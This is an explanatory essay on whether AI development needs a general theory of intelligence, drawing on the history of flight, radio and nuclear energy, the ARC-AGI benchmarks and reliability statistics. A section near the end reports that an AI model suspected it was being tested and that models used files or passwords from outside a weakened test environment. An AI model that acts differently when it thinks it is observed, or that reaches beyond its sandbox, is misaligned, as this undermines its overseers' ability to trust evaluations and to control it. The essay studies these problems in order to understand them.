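L is the lift in pounds, V the airspeed in miles per hour and A the area of the wing in square feet. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the force of the air on one square foot of flat plate at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, c, is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and depends on the wing's shape and angle. The formula summarised measurements and did not explain why wings produce lift.

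The Wright brothers expected their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, in a wind of 15 miles per hour. It could barely lift its own 100 pounds. NASA says the glider produced about a third of the lift they had predicted.

They first suspected k. Others had derived its accepted value, 0.005, from Smeaton's 1759 paper on windmills and water wheels, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Tests with kites and gliders suggested about 0.0033, close to the modern figure of 0.00326, so the old value was about 50% too high. But correcting it only reduced the predicted lift to two-thirds of the original figure, and the glider had produced one-third, which left another error of about a factor of two.

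In the autumn of 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel to measure c for themselves. Their balance compared the lift of a small model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same wind. The unknown k and the wind speed affect both forces equally, so they cancel out and leave c. NASA reports that the brothers tested more than fifty models. They found that the figures Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, had published were correct for his own short, rounded wings but did not apply to their long, thin, rectangular ones. This was a case of distribution shift, which measuring Lilienthal's wings more carefully would not have prevented.

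The Wright brothers compared their results with real flights, which nobody had done before, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a website on their work. They made their first powered flight in 1903.

The theory that explains lift by the circulation of air around a wing matured later. In 1918 Ludwig Prandtl published a version that covers the effect of a wing's proportions. For an ideal wing whose span is R times its width, the lift at a given small angle is proportional to:

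1 / (1 + 2/R)

This comes to 0.60 when R is 3 and 0.75 when R is 6, so the longer wing gets 25% more lift from each square foot. A designer with this formula can calculate some of what the Wrights had to find out by testing one model after another.

Engineers have never needed a complete theory of flight to build aircraft. In *The Physics of Intelligence*, Rao, who trained as an aerospace engineer, describes the engineering of flight as mature and the physics as "still actually quite mysterious".

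The Wrights managed without a theory of lift because they could measure lift and knew it had to exceed the weight of the aircraft and pilot. Pretraining loss is probably the nearest equivalent to lift in AI, since developers can measure and forecast it. But nobody knows how low the loss must be before a model can reliably do a company's accounts. A benchmark score is closer to what the company cares about, but it may turn out to be like Lilienthal's figures, which were correct for the cases he measured but misleading for a different design.

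### Radio and nuclear energy

Radio is on LeCun's list only because he compares it with information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. It also depends on the theory of electromagnetism, and that came first. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found that his equations for electricity and magnetism allowed waves to travel through empty space. Their speed depends on two constants, ε₀ and μ₀, that physicists can work out from experiments with electric charges and currents:

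speed = 1 / √(ε₀ × μ₀) ≈ 300,000 km per second

Maxwell's equations predicted electromagnetic waves that travel at the speed of light, and he concluded that light is such a wave. The equations also allowed much longer, invisible waves. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected them in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi used them to send messages. Engineers would probably have taken much longer to develop radio by tinkering, because they would have had little reason to look for the waves.

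Even in radio, practice soon got ahead of theory again. In 1901 Marconi reported receiving a signal from across the Atlantic, although physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines and go off into space. They later found that electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere send the waves back down.

Nuclear energy is an even better example of what engineers can do with a theory. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Suppose that each neutron leads to an average of r neutrons in the next generation. If r is less than 1, a single neutron will lead to this many in total:

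1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r reaches 1, the reaction keeps itself going. Suppose that engineers are stacking layers of uranium and graphite, and that each layer raises r by 0.05:

| Layer | r | Total neutrons for each starting neutron | 1 divided by that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | no limit | 0 |

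In theory, 1 divided by the total number of neutrons falls in a straight line as layers are added and reaches zero at the fifth layer, where the reaction sustains itself. A straight line through the totals for the second and third layers would instead predict about 17 neutrons at the fifth and give no warning of this. Enrico Fermi's team used the theory this way in Chicago in 1942 to predict, while they were still stacking the first reactor, when it would start.

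Kosoy wants a theory of AI that would let researchers predict abrupt changes in the same way, from data collected beforehand. Fermi's team still had to take measurements, but they knew what to plot. AI researchers have no such formula and don't know whether there is a similar threshold to look for.

But physicists had not predicted fission itself. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it by experiment in 1938. Fermi's group had fired neutrons at uranium four years earlier but misunderstood the result. Nguyen's example of semiconductors is also mixed. Radio operators used crystal detectors, an early semiconductor device, for decades before quantum theory explained them, but the inventors of the transistor already had the theory.

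### Alchemy and the vital force

Rahimi used alchemy as an example of practice without understanding, and it is also an example of a search that a good theory would have stopped. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who distinguishes between knowing that something works and knowing why. Before the Industrial Revolution, people mostly knew only that things worked, and they wasted effort trying to make gold and build perpetual motion machines. Someone who knew why things worked would have seen that these efforts were futile. Once steelmakers understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron, they could improve the process deliberately.

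Practice can produce useful results without theory. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) notes that alchemists apparently made many significant practical discoveries. According to Econlib, James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, one of the great machines of the Industrial Revolution, without relying on any broader scientific principle.

Alchemists had theories about how one metal could turn into another, and these theories encouraged them to keep trying for centuries. People looking for a general theory of intelligence could be making the same kind of mistake if no such theory exists.

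Yudkowsky and Soares take a more hopeful lesson from vitalism, the belief that living things depend on a special force. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". In 1903 he still said that biologists were returning to a vital principle. Friedrich Wöhler had made urea, which is found in urine, from non-living materials in 1828, though some historians think this did less to end vitalism than textbooks suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Kelvin mistook his own ignorance for a property of life, and that people who find intelligence ineffable are making the same mistake.

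In the same passage, Kelvin also thought that an animal's body is most probably not a heat engine, and he was right. A heat engine running between a body at 310 K and a room at 293 K could turn at most about 5% of its heat into work (Carnot's limit), but muscles turn roughly a fifth of the energy they use into work. So a theory that began with steam engines also rules out one explanation of how animals move. A general theory of intelligence would need to apply as broadly. But Carnot's limit doesn't explain how muscles do work, and biologists had to discover that separately.

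Most sceptics doubt that an explanation of intelligence will be compact, and biology gives them some support. Scientists replaced the vital force with a huge number of molecules and reactions, which take far longer to describe. The history of vitalism is still a good answer to the less common claim that science can never explain intelligence.

### Laws that don't predict cases

Scientists may also find a compact law and still be unable to predict what they want to know. Biologists can be confident that heavy use of an antibiotic will favour resistant bacteria, but they usually can't predict which mutation will spread in a particular hospital, or when. Ngo's comparison of intelligence with fitness relied on a similar gap between a general concept and particular cases.

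Turbulence is a purer example, because physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the first half of the nineteenth century. The number of points at which a computer must calculate the motion to simulate a turbulent flow in full grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, measures the fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. For an aeroplane wing, Re can easily be 10 million, which means about six million billion points. Engineers therefore use approximations and wind tunnels, even though they know the equations.

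Medical researchers know much of the relevant chemistry, yet about nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Doctors depend on the trials, which can be reliable even when nobody knows the mechanism. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis saw that far fewer mothers died when medical staff washed their hands. The Nobel Prize account suggests that his ideas might have had an earlier impact if he had known why and been able to prove it. A theory would have helped Semmelweis mainly to convince other people, since he already knew what to do.

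A theory of intelligence could be like any of these, and a company would still have to run trials to find out whether its new model could safely handle customers' money.

### How much the examples can prove

In LeCun's examples the theory came later, so they all come from fields that eventually got one. Nguyen's examples come from fields where theory led to successful technology. Neither list includes failed searches for a theory, which people tend to forget. Suppose researchers in 100 fields looked for a compact theory and 20 found one. If we remember all 20 successes but only 5 of the failures, we will think 80% of such searches succeed, when the true figure is 20%.

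One of the failures was an attempt by Kelvin and other physicists, starting in 1867, to explain the chemical elements as knotted rings in the ether, a substance they believed filled all of space. The idea was simple and elegant, and physicists worked on it seriously for years, but atoms turned out to be nothing like knotted rings.

Popular comparisons between AI and earlier technologies have the same problem, because they rely on cases where we already know a theory followed. In an interview for the Poggio Lab at MIT, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas likens today's AI to the steam engine before Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped to explain heat by the statistics of molecules. The interviewer mentions a similar comparison by the lab's head, Tomaso Poggio, in which AI is where electricity was after Volta's battery but before Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Both comparisons describe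 well how engineers can get ahead of theorists, but nobody knows whether a comparable theory of AI will follow.

Theory came late in these examples, but that also doesn't show it is unnecessary. Watt's engine, developed without thermodynamics, was about six times as efficient as the average Newcomen engine. Ships' engines became about three times as efficient between the 1860s and 1890, when engineers had the theory. But they also had stronger boilers and better valves, so it is hard to say how much of the gain was due to thermodynamics. Agüera y Arcas cites Benjamin Bratton's view that theory and practice take turns leading, which fits steam and radio better than either LeCun's rule or Nguyen's.

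Nguyen's claim is specifically about reliable technology, so we can check it against the old engines. Carr mentions a Newcomen engine, built between 1746 and 1760 at a colliery near Bristol, that ran until 1900. It was extremely reliable, and its builders knew nothing of thermodynamics. But it only ever pumped water out of one mine. Engineers had much more use for the theory when they wanted steamships to cross oceans, where coal was expensive and took up cargo space. If this is typical, a theory of intelligence will help a company more with new uses of its models than with jobs it has already tested them on.

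Nguyen accepts that medicine gets reliable results with only partial understanding, but thinks AI developers can do without a theory for a different reason. They can train a system directly on the score they want to raise, then measure it and try again, whereas doctors can't experiment so freely on patients. Nguyen thinks this might be enough to produce general AI, but not to ensure that a very capable system kept to its intended goals in circumstances beyond its training. This argument is more convincing than the historical generalisation because Nguyen identifies what developers could not learn by trial and error.

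LeCun's explanation for why theory comes late is also plausible, and it implies that more theorists will work on neural networks now that the networks matter so much. But their work may not produce a theory that can replace experiments, since turbulence has mattered to engineers for well over a century and they still need wind tunnels.

Rahimi was asking for less than LeCun thought. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, he writes that he doesn't think the problem is one of theory, and asks for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers share what they have learned. The Wrights did a simple experiment of this kind with their balance. It showed them which of their numbers they could trust, although it didn't explain lift.

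## Whether a theory would tell researchers how to test for general AI

The Wright brothers could test their wings because they knew that enough lift would keep an aircraft in the air. In an online discussion about joining the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), a commenter pointed out that AI researchers have nothing comparable to test for. They can study a system's inputs and outputs or its internal processes. Inputs and outputs can mislead, because a giant lookup table with a stored answer to every question would look intelligent. Internal processes are hard to judge because people think of intelligence as solving problems, and nobody knows which processes correspond to that. The commenter suggested searching for them in the human brain, and asked how anyone could test a theory of intelligence without spending years on a new system each time.

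One reply is that intelligence means responding well to a variable environment, so testers just need an environment with a wide range of problems. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure is a mathematical version of this reply. Variety rules out a literal lookup table, but not a program with a few hundred tricks that happen to cover the problems in the test. There are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a 30 by 30 grid with ten colours, for example, and no machine could store an answer for each. The reply also leaves open which problems to include and how much practice a system may have had on similar ones.

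### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made practice part of his definition of intelligence. He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that also work on other subjects. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers, so playing well is good evidence of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine.

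Chollet accepts that a test of skill is fine when the skill is all that anyone wants. A hospital that needs software to read X-rays can test it on X-rays. But if people want a system that can handle situations its developers didn't plan for, they need to measure how efficiently it acquires new skills, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. His full formula is long, but for a single task it comes to roughly:

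efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

A system's intelligence is then a weighted average over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar game equally well, and the game is equally far from what each has practised. One started with 20 units of relevant knowledge and needed 30 units of experience, while the other started with 400 and needed 600. On this game, the first system is 20 times as intelligent.

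The units are bits of information, based on the same uncomputable program lengths as Solomonoff's prior. So researchers can't use the definition to calculate a score for GPT-6, but they can learn from it what a fair test should control.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to roughly control these things. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet considers close to innate in people. Every puzzle has a different rule, which limits how much memorising answers helps.

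### How long the tests lasted

Theory gave Chollet reasons to leave vocabulary and general knowledge out of the first ARC test and to keep some of its puzzles secret. AI's progress influenced the later versions more than theory did. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, writes that "as frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them".

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, remained difficult for AI systems until recently. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%. Competing systems must run offline, and the final score comes from puzzles the teams haven't seen.

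The first two versions of ARC-AGI give the test-taker all the information at the start, so they measure what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls passive fluid intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

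The best verified score of a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%. Leading models therefore went from scoring below 1% on the new test to solving it in about six months. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the next version, ARC-AGI-4, as a test of open-ended innovation.

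Chollet's definition gives a good reason to replace a test whenever machines pass it, though doing so can look unfair. How much a task requires a system to generalize depends on what the system has already learned. A puzzle that was unfamiliar to the models of 2019 may be routine for later models trained on thousands of similar puzzles. If Chollet is right, no theory could supply a permanent test of general intelligence, because any fixed test becomes familiar.

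The definition was less useful for deciding what to test next. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning. These are sensible additions, but nobody derived them from the formula, and nobody can use it to work out whether the list is complete.

### One model with two scores

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

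| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The amount of reasoning makes a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the other. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with preserved reasoning and condensed histories.

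Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness in which a model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their weights. That score is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result.

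The higher scores are the better measure of capability, because the model was better equipped. It's less clear how much of those scores is due to the model itself. Letting a model remember its own reasoning seems no stranger than letting a person remember the previous move. Telling it to work like a physicist is more like giving it a method, which should count as built-in knowledge under Chollet's definition. A good theory would define where the system ends and its equipment begins. Without one, ARC Prize reasonably reports results for both harnesses.

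Neither score counts the experience a model gained in training. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so within the games it learned faster than most people. But by Ganguli's figures, a large language model trains on about 100,000 times as many words as a person hears or reads. Astra would look extremely inefficient if all of those words counted as experience. Counting only the relevant ones would require knowing how much of the internet is relevant to a game about coloured squares, which nobody knows.

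Some systems too limited to summarise a letter have also done quite well on the grid puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

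These results show that someone who knows only that a system scored 44% on a test of general intelligence can't tell whether it does anything else. They don't refute Chollet, though. Vakde's system learned from very little, so it may well be efficient, but only over a narrow range of tasks.

The winning competition systems raise a similar doubt. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It uses an open language model that Frieder compressed to fit on modest hardware. In the games, the system keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the scores to many such choices rather than to any single component. The competition runs on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. Chollet warned in 2019 that winning systems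 there were often too specialised to use on the real version of the problem.

### Inferring the method from the answer

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks that this doubt affects every possible benchmark. His argument goes like this:

1. A system passes a test that is meant to require general intelligence.
2. It may have used a general method, or a method that works only on this kind of test.
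3. A pass is what we would see in either case, so we can't infer from it that the method was general. In the same way, missing cookies don't reveal who took them.
4. More benchmarks don't solve the problem, because each one contains specific questions with known answers.
5. Researchers therefore need a theory of what general intelligence consists of, and experiments that can tell it apart from the alternatives.

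Roitblat imagines people labelling huge numbers of possible ARC grids with every transformation that would make sense to a human. A machine could then pass the test by reporting the labels, even though people had done all the abstraction and reasoning.

The argument is correct if we want proof, but a pass can still be evidence. Suppose we give a system a 50% chance of being general, and we think a general system would pass a set of secret puzzles 90% of the time and a system with test-specific tricks 30% of the time. One pass raises the chance that the system is general to 75%. A pass on a second, independent test with the same odds raises it to 90%. But if the same trick works on both tests, the second pass adds no evidence, so testers need to know which tricks are possible and where they would fail.

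Researchers can sometimes work out how to test for general AI without a theory of intelligence. One of Roitblat's examples is a draughtboard with two opposite corners missing. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A machine could try every arrangement. Someone with insight would notice that a domino always covers one red and one black square, and that the missing corners are both red. That leaves 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the dominoes can't cover them all.

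Both methods give the right answer on this board, but a tester can tell them apart by using a larger one. A complete 8-by-8 board has about 13 million domino arrangements, and a complete 12-by-12 board has about 5 × 10¹⁶. A machine that relies on trying arrangements would take far longer on the larger board, while one that counts colours would take only slightly longer. The tester only needs to understand the two methods. Roitblat mentions similar work on animals, in which psychologists tried to find out whether an animal had learned a concept or just a set of specific associations. They did this without a general theory of intelligence.

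Step 5 is therefore too strong as an argument for a general theory, but a theory would still help testers decide which problems are of the same type. Roitblat notes elsewhere in the paper that a pocket calculator can solve a nearly endless number of problems, and concludes that generality depends on how many types of problem a system can solve. People can classify the same problems differently, though. Long multiplication and long division look like different types to a schoolchild, even though someone comparing arithmetic with diplomacy would put them together. A good theory of intelligence would group problems by whether success at one carries over to another, and testers could then take one sample from each group. Roitblat says he doesn't have such a theory.

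Some of his evidence is also out of date. He wrote that AI models could report insights that people had already published but could not solve insight problems with no known answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. The conjecture is that any network of points and lines has a collection of loops that covers every line exactly twice, as long as removing a single line never splits any part of the network in two. The proof doesn't show how the model found it, but the model can't have memorised it, because no earlier proof was known.

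### A general system that looks like a narrow one

A developer who wants to know which training conditions produce general ability needs a way to tell when a training run has produced it. Ruthenis, who believes that general intelligence is all or nothing, claims that behaviour alone would not reveal it, because a weak general AI, at or below the human level, would look just like a very capable system without general intelligence. By the time the difference was obvious, the AI might already be dangerous.

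In a discussion of this claim, Ruthenis considered an apparently good test. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew up to some date, then see whether it could make the discoveries that people made afterwards. The difficulty is choosing how long a period to use:

- If the period is short, most of the work behind each discovery may already be in the training data. A human biologist who needed an idea from physics might have to work it out again from first principles, which takes real scientific ability. A language model has read both subjects and may only need to combine them.
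- If the period is long, say from 1940 to 2020, combining known ideas won't be enough. But most people could not make eighty years of discoveries either, so a weak general AI would fail along with the narrow one.

Ruthenis accepts that some period in between might work, but doubts that anyone could identify it.

The other participant in the discussion proposed removing a subject from the training data instead of a period of time. Developers could filter out everything about complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, and then give the AI the questions that led people to invent the subject. This is a better test because the developers control what the AI has to work out for itself. It would be expensive because it needs a separate pretraining run, and the filtering would be difficult because traces of complexity theory turn up in textbooks on many other subjects.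 The result would be informative even if the AI reinvented only part of the subject.

The same participant asked how Ruthenis knew that humans are generally intelligent. Ruthenis relied mainly on introspection, a theoretical argument, and the fact that we haven't yet met anything we can't model. The participant found it more convincing that people turned out to be able to do science even though their ancestors never had. If this behavioural evidence is good enough for humans, similar evidence should count for machines, provided that testers know what the machines have trained on.

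GPT-5.6 Sol fits poorly with the claim that general AI would first appear in a weak form. In the same month, it was credited with proving a famous conjecture and scored below 8% on games that ordinary people can finish. Its memory settings explain part of the low score, but even a score three times as high would be well below the human level. A system that is far above the human level in one area and below it in another may never go through a stage where it resembles an ordinary person. Ruthenis could reply that the proof was a clever combination of known ideas. That reply is hard to refute without an agreed way to tell a combination from a discovery, which a theory could provide.

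The theory might also show that generality increases gradually, as the other participant expects, rather than appearing suddenly during a training run. Developers could then stop looking for a threshold and measure how far each change in training extends a model's abilities. They can already do this by training pairs of small networks that differ in one respect and testing both on a subject absent from their training data.

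### What a clean record can prove

Most companies care less about whether a model is generally intelligent than about whether it will keep working. Suppose a company picks 3,000 tasks at random from the work it has planned for a model, and the model completes all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate is p, and failures are independent, the chance of a perfect record is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

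When p is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. It applies to light bulbs as well as chatbots, and using it doesn't require knowing how either works.

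A stricter guarantee requires many more trials. To show that fewer than one task in a million fails, the company would need about 3 million trials without a failure. The guarantee also covers only the same model doing the same mix of tasks. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a foreign tax form that the model always gets wrong. A sample of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of including none of these forms. If the company then expands abroad and the forms become 5% of the work, the failure rate will be at least 5%, fifty times the limit the company thought it had proved.

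Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out in 2010 how much can go wrong when the cases change. Their bound applies to systems that sort cases into two groups, such as honest and fraudulent payments:

error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

Two rules that the system could have learned may disagree with each other at one rate on the test cases and at another on the cases in use. The divergence, d, is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs of rules. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in testing and in use that any one of these rules can achieve.

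If a system makes 2% errors in testing, ½d is 15% and λ is 1%, its error rate in use could be as high as:

2% + 15% + 1% = 18%

The bound comes from comparing the system with the best single rule. In use, the system can be wrong only where that rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most 15 percentage points more often in use than in testing, and in testing they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The system's error rate in use is therefore at most 15 percentage points plus its error rate in testing and the rule's error rates in testing and in use, for a total of 18%.

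The bound is only an upper limit, and the real error rate might stay at 2%. The company can't calculate that limit in advance. To estimate d, it needs payments from the new situation, and to estimate λ, it also needs to know which of those payments are fraudulent. It can get both for last month's payments but not for next year's. This is partly because fraudsters will change their methods once they learn what the system catches, and no theory of intelligence includes what a particular group of fraudsters will do.

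A theory could also tighten the bound by narrowing the set of rules to consider. The divergence is the worst case over every rule that the system could have learned. A large neural network could represent an enormous number of rules, including pairs that agree on every test case and disagree on nearly every new one, so ½d can be close to 100%, which makes the bound useless. A theory of how networks learn might show that training rarely produces most of these rules. For example, if it showed that a network had learned to carry rather than memorised two-digit sums, researchers could expect it to get three-digit sums right too.

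Zhou and colleagues rate what each task demands. This is a practical substitute for a theory, but it only works for differences that somebody thought to rate.

### When a model suspects a test

These calculations assume that the test doesn't change how the system behaves. A light bulb can't detect that it is in a laboratory, but an AI model may suspect that it is being tested. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in one, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

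If the same share applied to 3,000 trials without a failure, the model would have considered the possibility in 2,880 of them. If those trials don't count as evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, 120 remain, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

This is a pessimistic way to count. A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and may behave the same way whatever it believes. Models might also consider this just as often during ordinary work, which would make the trials fairly representative. Developers could check by counting how often it happens in normal use. But they mostly learn what a model suspects by reading its visible reasoning, and the institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

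Good results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Better training probably explains much of the improvement, but the two percentages alone don't show how much.

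Testers would need to know what inside the model represents that it is being tested, so that they could remove it and rerun the test. That takes a theory of the finished system, or at least good tools for examining it, and even a perfect definition of intelligence would not help.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows how testers reach a conclusion without either. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

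An argument from limited capability is sensible while models remain limited. Testers can give a model every advantage and see whether it still fails, without knowing what it would want to do. But each new model weakens the argument, and judging how long it will hold requires forecasts of capability, which people hoped a theory would provide. Examples that METR saw, but that Anthropic withheld from the public version, suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, which outsiders could not have learned from any theory.

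### Questions with no general answer

In the 1950s the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and only some programs have it. Giving a correct answer to every solvable puzzle is such a property, so there can be no universal test for it.

This matters less for real AI than it may seem. A language model that accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts. That number is finite, so in principle someone could try them all, though there are far too many to try in practice. Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Programmers regularly prove that a particular program for sorting a list is correct, because they know how it works. Researchers might likewise prove useful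 things about particular kinds of network, unless the networks' behaviour is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them.

Even then, the proof would need a precise statement of what the network is supposed to do. One sentence is enough for sorting a list, but a statement for handling a company's correspondence would have to cover what customers will ask, which answers would satisfy them, and what the law will require by then. The company would still have to learn these things by observing its model in use, starting with jobs where mistakes do little harm.

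## Whether a general theory of intelligence is a sensible research goal

A theory that left so much to observation could still be worth looking for. People can decide whether to spend money and time on the search without first settling whether the theory exists. Kosoy's team of two spent about $400,000 in a year, so ten years of similar work would cost about $4 million. If a successful theory saved one company a wasted $100 million training run, the search would be worth funding at any chance of success above 4%. If the theory also had an even chance of arriving too late to be used, the threshold would be 8%. Someone who doubts that a theory exists might therefore fund the search because it is cheap, while someone who is sure that one exists might refuse because they expect the search to take fifty years.

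The threshold depends on how soon the theory is needed, what an unfinished theory is worth, who would use it, and whether it would help people build dangerous AI.

| | General theory of intelligent agents | Learning mechanics | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Unknown | Good for loss and training settings, unknown for skills | High while training methods stay the same |
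| Time needed | Probably decades | About ten years for the main open problems, according to supporters | Months |
| Value of partial results | Low until someone connects them to real networks | Immediate | Immediate, but they go out of date |
| Likely users | Safety researchers and designers of future AI | Developers | Developers, customers and regulators |
| Risk of speeding up dangerous AI | Small at first, possibly very large later | Moderate, because it makes training cheaper | Small |

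People who think intelligence is too varied for one theory would divide research funding among theories of separate abilities. This is safer, because each theory can succeed even if the others fail, but it means giving up on predicting abilities that nobody has studied yet.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's attempt

Within AI safety, MIRI made the main attempt at a general theory of intelligence. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes its changes of plan in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such AI safe. In 2013 its main focus became Agent Foundations, which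 is mathematical research on what an agent is and how it should reason.

Its best-known result is probably logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Nobody can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so 10% is a sensible probability that it is a 7. But the definition of π determines the digit, so ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1. Garrabrant's team treated probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements. They required that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can win an unlimited amount. They found an algorithm that meets this requirement and proved that its prices eventually become sensible, even for statements it has no time to check.

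Logical induction solved an important problem for theories like AIXI, because every real agent has to reason about things it can't fully work out. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees only hold eventually, which could mean after a very long time. It has not predicted what any language model can do.

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. Three years later Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". Soares was not writing about Agent Foundations, but Bourgon's assessment, which covers both lines of research, is that neither MIRI nor anyone else has made much progress compared with what safety requires.

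In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time. Politicians and the public had also taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It now wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand the subject far better. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

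MIRI gave up on finishing the theory in time, but it did not conclude that no theory exists. Agent Foundations was a small organisation's main focus for only about four years, so its record is weak evidence about whether a theory can be found. MIRI's decision is stronger evidence about whether one can be finished in time, because the people who made it badly wanted the theory to succeed.
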